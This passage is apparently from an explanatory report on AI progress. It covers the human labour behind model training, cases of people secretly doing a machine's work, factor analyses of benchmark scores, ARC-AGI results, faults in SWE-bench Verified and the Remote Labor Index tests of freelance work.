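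No rater takes part in this last step, so the choices of about 40 people can shape a model's answers to millions of users. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time when both models were the same size. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3. When a task required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Most of the raters were contractors who had also supplied the training data, but a separate group, hired without the screening test, liked InstructGPT about as much.

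### Who does the work, and for what pay

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri named this workforce in *Ghost Work* (2019), a book based on research in India and the United States. They studied people who did small jobs online, such as tagging pictures or checking a user's identity, for customers who often assumed that software was doing them. They argued that such work would not simply disappear as software improved, because each advance lets companies attempt something new, and people then have to handle the parts that the software cannot yet manage.

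Nobody knows how many people do data work. *AFP* refers to millions worldwide, and WageIndicator's *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026) to tens of millions. Farrell and colleagues' figure of tens of thousands covers only people who rate the outputs of large models, while the higher figures also include people who moderate posts or label street scenes for self-driving cars. WageIndicator campaigns on pay and published its figure in an advertisement for a webinar. Much of the work goes to countries with low wages, including Kenya, India, the Philippines, Venezuela and Egypt. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues describe the Egyptian case in *Data Work in Egypt* (2025).

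People with professional qualifications now do more of the work on leading language models. Scale AI started by labelling data for self-driving cars. It later recruited people to write and rate chatbot answers, as did Surge AI. Turing began by supplying software engineers. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and switched to providing training data when AI developers kept asking it for experts. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025.

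Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to Ifeng. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Mercor took on about 30,000 contractors during 2025. These figures measure different things, and there seems to be no independent count. Revenue also gives a rough idea of the size of the business. AI for Social Impact's newsletter *Deep Dive* reports that Surge took in more than $1.2 billion in 2024, and that Handshake AI's annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion.

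Pay varies enormously. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. That is at least 200 times what Sama's workers took home, though an advertised rate is little guide to how many hours a person will get.

The experience of a writer whom *Ifeng* interviewed under the pseudonym Katya shows why the hours matter. She had moved from journalism to content marketing, much of which AI then automated. An advertisement offering at least $45 an hour for copywriting led her to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her and she agreed to install monitoring software on her computer. She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well, though nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started and was soon cancelled.

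Other Mercor contractors filed three class actions over seven months challenging its treatment of workers as independent contractors, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. The article also reports that in November 2025 some contractors accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them work on a different project at a much lower hourly rate. At least seven more class actions followed after hackers broke into the company's systems in spring 2026. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor told The Wall Street Journal it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in these suits.

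Conditions are often poor in less specialised work too, including in rich countries. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes American data workers who earn low wages and are not paid while they wait for tasks or complete training. The workers also value the flexibility, and some can do this work when other jobs are out of reach. The two organisations surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15. One is a union that wants to recruit such workers, and the sample is small, so the survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

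The disputes elsewhere are similar. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, lists several:

- In 2025, workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI said they earned less than the legal minimum wage.
- In September 2025, media reported that the contractor GlobalLogic had dismissed people who were improving Google's Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions.
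- In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike.

Workers have little protection if a client leaves. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, mostly for outsourcing firms that serve companies such as Meta and Google. Meta was withdrawing from the country when WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, carried out their survey.

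### When people do the machine's job

All the work described so far could produce a system that runs without the workers. Sometimes, however, a customer pays for automation and a person secretly does the task. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the service would continue if the workers stopped. A chatbot would keep answering even if every rater resigned, though its successor might be worse.

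American prosecutors allege that the shopping app Nate depended almost entirely on human workers. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million and told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping site, with people stepping in only in unusual cases. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors also say that Saniger restricted access to the internal figures and told staff to keep them secret.

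According to the indictment, a storm in the Philippines in October 2021 caused a backlog, and Nate opened another call centre in Romania. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* adds that Saniger allegedly had workers put investors' orders first so that the investors would not notice the delay. These remain allegations, and Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports.

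Amazon's Just Walk Out is a more difficult case. Shoppers take what they want and leave, and the system uses cameras and shelf sensors to calculate the bill. In April 2024 a story spread that about 1,000 people in India were really doing the work. Singh, in Business Standard, repeated the claim that they had reviewed 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon's target was 50 per 1,000, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*.

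The claim came from an article The Information had published a year earlier. In the publication's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, Theo Wayt complains that the viral version distorted that article. The original reported that more than 1,000 people in India labelled footage to train the system and double-checked some sales. Amazon (2024) replied that its software generates receipts automatically, without staff watching live video, and that its staff label data as people do for any AI system. It acknowledged elsewhere that staff also check a "small minority" of visits when the software is unsure.

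Amazon has a good case against the story that workers in India were secretly acting as cashiers, but it has not published a review rate that would settle how much help the system needed. A rate of 70% would mean that Amazon could not yet rely on the system without a large human staff. The software could still have got far fewer than 70% of bills wrong, because a cautious system might send many correct bills for checking.

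Home robots combine both kinds of work, usually openly. 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, and customers can book sessions for an employee in California to steer it through chores. DroneXL (2025) reports that when The Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, a person controlled every action. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that by early 2026 NEO could do very basic tasks alone, such as opening a door. The operator does the robot's job, and the recordings also help train the robot to do it without an operator.

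1X now claims that NEO can collect its own data and learn new skills without operators, but OODA Loop notes that the company has not specified which functions will work without help when deliveries begin.

In San Francisco, Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a humanoid cleaner. One customer said a person controlled it throughout. The chief executive, Alexander Koch, describes technicians who supervise an AI system and can take over, but he concedes that people still do most of the directing. Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?* reports his estimate that the technicians will no longer be needed around 2028 or 2029.

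Some operators guide robots to train them, not to serve customers. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day guiding a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. This is ordinary training and deceives nobody, though a video of the robot might mislead someone who didn't know that Flores was steering it.

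### What AI feedback and automatic checks have replaced

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, which gives a model a written list of principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers to fit the principles, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that fits a principle better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, as they do with human choices in RLHF. The first version used AI choices to make the model less harmful but still relied on people to judge how helpful it was.

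Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback in 2023. On a summarising task, human judges preferred the model trained with AI feedback to one trained only on examples 71% of the time, and preferred the model trained with human feedback 73% of the time. For a task like that, AI raters are a practical substitute for human ones. But AI raters have learned what good work looks like mainly from people, and they can add faults of their own. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

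In mathematics and code, developers often need no rater because a program can check the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on this approach in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. It learned to reason through problems without any written examples of how to do so, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages halfway through. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand curated examples and a reward model for general helpfulness.

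Few jobs have such clear checks, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write standards for work like financial analysis and advertising, according to Ifeng. A model can then grade work against those standards, but a person still has to decide what counts as good work.

AI feedback has replaced much repetitive rating, and automatic checks have made many demonstrations unnecessary. OpenAI's use of earlier models to supervise Astra suggests that the replacement is continuing. People still choose the goals, write most of the standards for work that a program cannot check, and investigate when a high score looks suspicious. The growth of companies such as Handshake AI fits Gray and Suri's prediction that automation creates new work on tasks that machines cannot yet do. That growth could be temporary, because a model that has learned from enough rubrics may be able to write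 good ones itself.

### Credit, cost and capability

The labour argument is right that data workers deserve credit for gains in AI. InstructGPT had the same design as the GPT-3 model of the same size and differed only in the human data used for further training, which was enough to make raters prefer it by a wide margin. A company that credits such a gain to its engineers alone leaves out people who did necessary work. *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says* (Combs, 2025) describes an Oxford Economics report that called data annotators a "key enabler of AI growth".

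Pay depends partly on how many others could do the job and how easily a client can take it elsewhere, so low pay doesn't show that the work matters little. Kenyan labellers can do valuable work and still have almost no bargaining power, while a lawyer can charge $400 an hour partly because she has other well-paid work.

The effect on cost depends on when people do the work. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for rubrics, and the resulting model writes 100 million letters. The rubrics cost one cent a letter, and that figure falls as the model writes more. If a worker on $6 an hour instead spends three minutes checking every letter, each check costs 30 cents, however many letters the model writes. Whether AI can make a service almost free therefore depends partly on how much live help it needs.

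Live human help also limits what a demonstration can prove about a system's capability. If prosecutors are right about Nate, people made its purchases, so those purchases were not evidence of machine ability. Help that ended before the test began does not undermine the evidence in the same way, just as a surgeon who learned from teachers, textbooks and examiners still performs the operation herself.

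Even the training work may add less to a model's abilities than the change in its answers suggests. InstructGPT followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and very little of it concerned code. GPT-3 could already do these things, but it needed more careful prompting. The raters seem to have made these existing abilities easier to use, rather than teaching each one separately.

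The labour argument would count against *general* ability if training for one occupation did little to improve a model's work in others. Suppose a model drafts good contracts only after lawyers have written thousands of rubrics, and then needs thousands more from accountants before it can prepare a tax return. It would be learning one occupation at a time, much like the system trained on a list of chosen tasks that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call narrow. A developer could test this by training a model on rubrics from some occupations and evaluating it on others. The companies with enough rubrics to run that test have an interest in the result, so the test would be more convincing if outsiders chose the occupations.

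## Do rising scores across many tests show one general ability?

Training a model for one kind of work may or may not improve its other work, and psychologists have asked a similar question about people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He attributed this to a single underlying ability, *g*, or general intelligence. If AI models show the same pattern, it might be evidence that they too have a general ability and not just a collection of separate skills.

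It is well established that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between scores on different tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the scores move perfectly in step. A single statistical dimension, called the *general factor*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores across many tests. Psychologists still disagree about what causes it.

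### One factor in five tests

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for a general factor in AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

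Krakauer uses principal component analysis. He rescales each benchmark so that its scores have a variance of 1, which gives the five benchmarks a total variance of 5. He then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The variance along that combination is the first *eigenvalue*. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance along any combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The five eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03.

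The first combination therefore accounts for 4.50 ÷ 5, or 90%, of all the variation. (The published values add up to 5.03, so at least one is slightly off, but this barely affects the result.) A second calculation gives the effective number of dimensions:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of their squares) = 25 ÷ 20.4 ≈ 1.2

The answer would be 5 if the five benchmarks were unrelated, because each eigenvalue would be 1, and it would be 1 if every model's scores moved perfectly in step. So the five benchmarks, despite their very different subject matter, did little more than rank the models on a single scale.

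Larger studies have found much the same. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between scores on the 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

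These percentages are higher than the usual figures for people, but that does not make models more generally intelligent than people. Some of the tests in Ilić and Gignac's study have thousands of questions, so luck affects the models' scores very little, whereas people's scores suffer when they get tired and lose concentration. Across the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full battery for people. None of them measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac considered their tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems acceptable at best.

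For these reasons Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general *ability*". They think it may reflect achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training, rather than intelligence. Krakauer cites them as concluding that it is achievement, but they leave the question open.

### Why one factor need not mean one ability

A general factor could appear even if models had no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about people in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36 ÷ 60, or 0.6. With five such tests, the first principal component would account for 68% of the variation, even though being good at one skill does not predict being good at another.

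Language models seem especially likely to produce a pattern like this because companies train them on overlapping collections of internet text. A company with more data and computing power can also improve a model's knowledge of law, chemistry and programming at the same time. Krakauer calls the statistical regularity psychometric *g* and a single mental capacity that would cause it psychological *g*. His 90% figure establishes only psychometric *g*.

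Release dates have a similar effect. Unlike human test-takers, models are generally improved versions of those tested before them, so older models do badly on everything and newer ones do well. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Time therefore explains only part of the pattern, because models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark still tended to be unusually good on the others.

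A newer study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), finds a larger role for release date, but with less certainty. It used a July 2026 leaderboard with complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, where one model can appear several times with different settings. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation shared by the benchmarks, and 59.6% after an adjustment for release date. But the uncertainty interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The adjustment also removes some real progress, since newer models may well have more general ability than older ones.

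Zhu then asked how well one can predict a model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the others. This bears on *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a test of professional work ranks models the same way as a set of exams, calling it a test of work adds little. Four of the 12 benchmarks were meant to resemble paid or practical work. A simple average of the other 11 scores predicted 77% of the variation on these four. Using three factors raised this to 81%, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models on this leaderboard, but it probably misses some further structure.

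The number of factors researchers find also depends on their tests and rules. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in 29 models. Another group, whose work Zhu cites, found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a single factor that tracked model size. After Kearns allowed for size, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, close to the human figure.

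A more basic limit is that factor analysis describes how test-takers differ, so it cannot detect an ability that all of them lack. It also doesn't measure how capable they are. Researchers have found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer, though none of these animals has human-level intelligence.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer's title refers to a fall as well as a rise. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using four benchmarks because more models had scores on them.

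| Period | Number of models | General factor's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was emerging, which separates depth of search from breadth of recall. He admits that four models are too few to test this statistically. When he instead pooled all the models and added them one at a time, the general factor's share on the four benchmarks never dropped below 90%.

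He has somewhat better evidence for an earlier fall. On the five-benchmark set, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. He attributes this to companies specialising their models in different ways. The fall happened before the reasoning models arrived, so they cannot have caused it.

The general factor's share can also fall without specialisation, if the models become more alike in general ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a part specific to the test, and the specific parts have a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9 among the models, the correlation between any two tests is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9, and the general factor's share on five tests is (1 + 4 × 0.9) ÷ 5, or 92%. If the variance of general ability drops to 2.5, the correlation falls to 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.71, and the share falls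 to 77%.

That matches Krakauer's result, even though no model in the example has specialised. The only change is that the models' general ability is about half as spread out. Something like this may well have happened in his data, because average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods and models near the top of a test have less room to differ. The fall is weak evidence that AI is moving away from general intelligence, and the 90% is also weak evidence that general intelligence has arrived.

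### An uneven profile

Another approach is to compare models with people, ability by ability, rather than with each other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI only if it can handle as wide a range of mental tasks as a well-educated adult and do them at least as well. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, who later co-wrote the reply to *Nature*. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human tests, and made each worth 10 points.

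| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, which involves tasks like recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Few people have a profile like this. The factor analyses described above could not have revealed it, because their benchmarks did not test long-term memory. Even if they had, there would have been no differences to analyse if every model had scored zero.

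The total score is much less informative than the ten separate scores. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights and doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions should count as generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average lets strength in one area hide the absence of ability in another. One alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. This seems too harsh, because it would give GPT-5 zero, the same as a system that can do nothing.

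The definition also leaves unclear how much help a system can have and still qualify. Aguilera Briones notes that it leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. Many products also help the model by storing notes about a user outside it and feeding them back in later, which Reynolds regards as faking persistent memory. But a user who only wants the assistant to remember an address may not care where it is stored.

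In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published scoring of GPT-6 Astra. Some of the gaps may have closed since GPT-5. That model scored zero on adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, but Astra does this well in ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a way to make such profiles more useful. Testers would give the same tasks to a system and a sample of people, then report where the system ranks among them on each of ten faculties. A system could be above the median on all ten, for example, or in the 99th percentile on some and below the median on others. This would supply part of what the *Levels of AGI* grid lacks.

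### ARC-AGI and the test of novelty

A model may have practised for any of these tests. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to measure how well a system handles tasks it has not seen before. ARC-AGI has had three versions.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
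| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | the same, but with several rules that interact | single digits | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | play unfamiliar games without instructions, in few moves | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

AI systems took about five years to score well on the first version of ARC-AGI, less than one year on the second, and about six months on the third. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, between the dates of the two results shown. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says that people can solve every game.

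ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark's games as the lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. Failure on these games matters because a system that cannot find out what a small game requires will probably struggle with a vague assignment at work. Success is less conclusive, because the games leave out most of what makes real assignments difficult, such as incomplete records and colleagues who disagree.

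Progress may have been fast because the models became better at learning unfamiliar things, or because developers trained them for this type of puzzle. OpenAI, for example, trained o3 on much of ARC-AGI-1's public training set. The rules permitted this, and o3 still had to solve puzzles it had not seen, but it had already trained on that kind of puzzle. Likewise, a person who practises Sudoku gets better at new grids without becoming better at learning in general.

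Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because ARC Prize used two harnesses. The standard one, which treats every company's model alike, deleted Astra's reasoning after each move. The second kept the reasoning, using features that OpenAI had designed.

A sceptic can attribute those 37 points to human engineering, because OpenAI's staff, not the model, decided what the model should keep and wrote the software to keep it. Rival models might also have scored higher with similar support, so it isn't fair to compare 99.9% with their scores on the standard harness. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like result.

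On the other hand, the second harness preserved Astra's own reasoning, and nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by erasing her memory of her own thoughts after every move. Krakauer similarly argues that testing a model without the tools it normally uses is like forbidding a literate person to write anything down. If the harness contained no hints about the games, Astra still had to discover the rules itself.

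The second reading is more persuasive as an account of what Astra can do, but the first is right about how to compare companies. One can judge a harness by asking whether it would help equally with a task its designers had never heard of. General memory passes this test, but a built-in strategy for exploring grids would not. Even the favourable reading, though, concerns only memory within a single game. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 could not retain what it learned from one session to the next, and memory within a game does not solve that problem.

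OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which published both scores, says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The two statements are compatible because a system can score near the maximum on a test of one important ability while lacking others.

Another criticism is that ARC scores do not predict much. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found in *On the Measure of a Model* that models that did better on ARC's first two versions were not necessarily the ones people preferred on LMArena, where users compare two answers and choose one. But users may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well laid out, so this mismatch is only weak evidence against ARC.

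### When the test itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The system receives a description of a fault and edits the code, and automated tests check whether the repair works.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors examined the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer could score no more than about 84%.

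The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which inflates scores, whereas faulty tests lower them. The two faults can combine. If a test requires a detail missing from the problem description, a model trained on the original fix can pass while a better programmer fails. A small lead near the top of such a benchmark could reflect memorization as easily as skill.

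These faults do not show that models cannot program. The benchmark rejected some correct solutions, so some models were better than their scores suggested, and a model that has seen a few problems may still be able to solve the rest unaided. OpenAI chose to audit problems that models had failed, so its figure of 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. The audit is mainly a reason to give this benchmark less weight, and it supports neither claims of AGI nor denials of it.

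Leaks could matter more for the general factor. A company that lets test questions into its training data is likely to do so for several tests, which would raise a model's scores together and make separate cases of memorisation look like one broad ability. Some evidence suggests this effect is small. Zhu reports that in a related study, removing the benchmarks that researchers had flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. This covers only the leaks that someone had noticed.

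*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends tests with new questions every month and tightly guarded sets of hidden questions. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and its human authors directed and checked the work. New questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on questions of the same type.

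### What would tell one ability from many skills

Good models would do well on most tests whether they had a single general ability or many overlapping skills, so more correlations between existing benchmarks will not show which they have. A transfer test, like the one suggested earlier for occupations, could distinguish the two. If a model trained further on programming alone also improves at tasks that share little content with programming, the training has strengthened something general. If the gains fade quickly as tasks become less similar to programming, the model is probably acquiring separate skills.

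The results should also show where a system fails, because averages can mislead. Dhar and colleagues describe two systems with the same average score, one of which fails only the hardest tasks while the other fails easy ones. The first is more dependable. They propose measuring generality as 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes across levels of difficulty. But by this formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder scores 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 scores 0.43, although it can do everything the first can and more. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing systems with similar overall ability.

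Another test would be to score a model on a new kind of task on the day it appears, before any developer can train for it. In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed something similar. He wanted experts on human intelligence to write a new set of IQ tests, which a machine would have to take using only the programs it already had.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5%, although leading models already did very well on exams and on ARC-AGI-1. This seems to support the sceptics, because a strong general ability should have carried over better. But the initial score was low partly because ARC-AGI's designers look for tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard. Tests written only about people's weaknesses could make people look equally incapable. To find out whether new models start from a higher level on unfamiliar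 tasks, testers would have to choose the tasks without first checking which ones AI fails.

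## How much open-ended work can current systems do on their own?

Unlike a puzzle game, which gives the player one small problem at a time, a job at work may take several days, and much can go wrong before it is finished. How independent a system is depends on which parts of the job it can manage without a person. These parts form a rough scale of independence, illustrated here with a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, a project from one of the tests discussed below.

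| Step | What it takes | In the case of the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a given task | producing what the instructions ask for | animating the scenes to fit a voice recording |
| Planning | turning a loose goal into smaller tasks | deciding which scenes to make, and in what order |
| Noticing and repairing errors | checking the work against its purpose | seeing that the truck changes colour halfway through |
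| Persisting for days | keeping the goal and earlier decisions in view | working through a week of revisions |
| Choosing what to work on | judging what is worth doing | concluding that the company needs a better website more than an advertisement |

A system can reach a higher step on the ladder before a lower one. For example, it might keep working toward a goal for days and still plan badly. The lower steps are much easier to test, so there is far more evidence about them.

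### Carrying out a whole job

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to testing the first step under commercial conditions, because most of its tasks are jobs that freelancers had already done for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects and ended up with 240, including work in 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median job took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average time was higher, at 28.9 hours, because a few jobs took more than 100.

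An agent receives the client's brief and files and must hand in finished work. Trained evaluators compare this work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Three evaluators therefore judge each project as a whole, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, although agreement is easy when nearly all the work is unacceptable.

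The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026. The last column follows from the rates.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Early reports gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Even the figure for all 240 is imprecise. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. Neither organisation seems to have published a score for a later model, such as GPT-6 Astra.

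The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is partly due to better testing conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, one hour to work and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 an agent could have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its work. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which worked under nearly the same conditions. Fable 5's rate was almost twice as high, though its budget was $150 instead of $50 because it costs more to run. So the models themselves have probably improved a lot, but it is hard to say how much of the sixfold rise is due to them.

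Most of the work is still not good enough to sell. At the launch, evaluators described 46% of the failures as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, and some as both. When a client wanted a different stone in the 3D model of an engagement ring, Fable 5 did much better than its predecessors, but the ring's prongs still looked crude.

Newer results come from tests that a program can grade. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or finding out why a payment system has failed. In November 2026 the best system, Gemini 4 Carbon, completed 45.9% of them and Astra completed 42.6%. (OpenAI reported 59.3% for Astra at launch, so the version and settings evidently matter.) With partial credit Astra scored 73.1%, so it earned about half the credit on the tasks it failed. On other tests in Snorkel AI's list, the best systems score 46% on legal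 work but only 16% on building financial models, so no single percentage describes how much office work AI can do.

### Planning the work

The brief for an RLI project already specifies what the client wants, so the agent does not have to find out. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider this a general weakness of such tests. They compared RLI with GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work. In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on RLI. In all three, the system gets one fixed prompt, works alone and submits one set of results. An employee would normally ask questions, get feedback along the way and take account of company policy.

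In an analysis published with the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole jobs. They expect jobs to change much as programming has, with programmers now writing less code by hand and spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

Their argument is convincing about planning, since a test can't measure how well a system works out a client's wishes if the brief states them. But self-contained tasks may not always make AI look more capable than it is. An RLI agent has to guess when a brief is ambiguous, while a freelancer can ask the client. RLI's designers also left out back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, although programming is one of AI's strongest skills.

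There is much less direct evidence about planning. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists planning experiments, exercising research judgement and producing reliable results among the things OpenAI's agents still do poorly.

### Noticing and repairing errors

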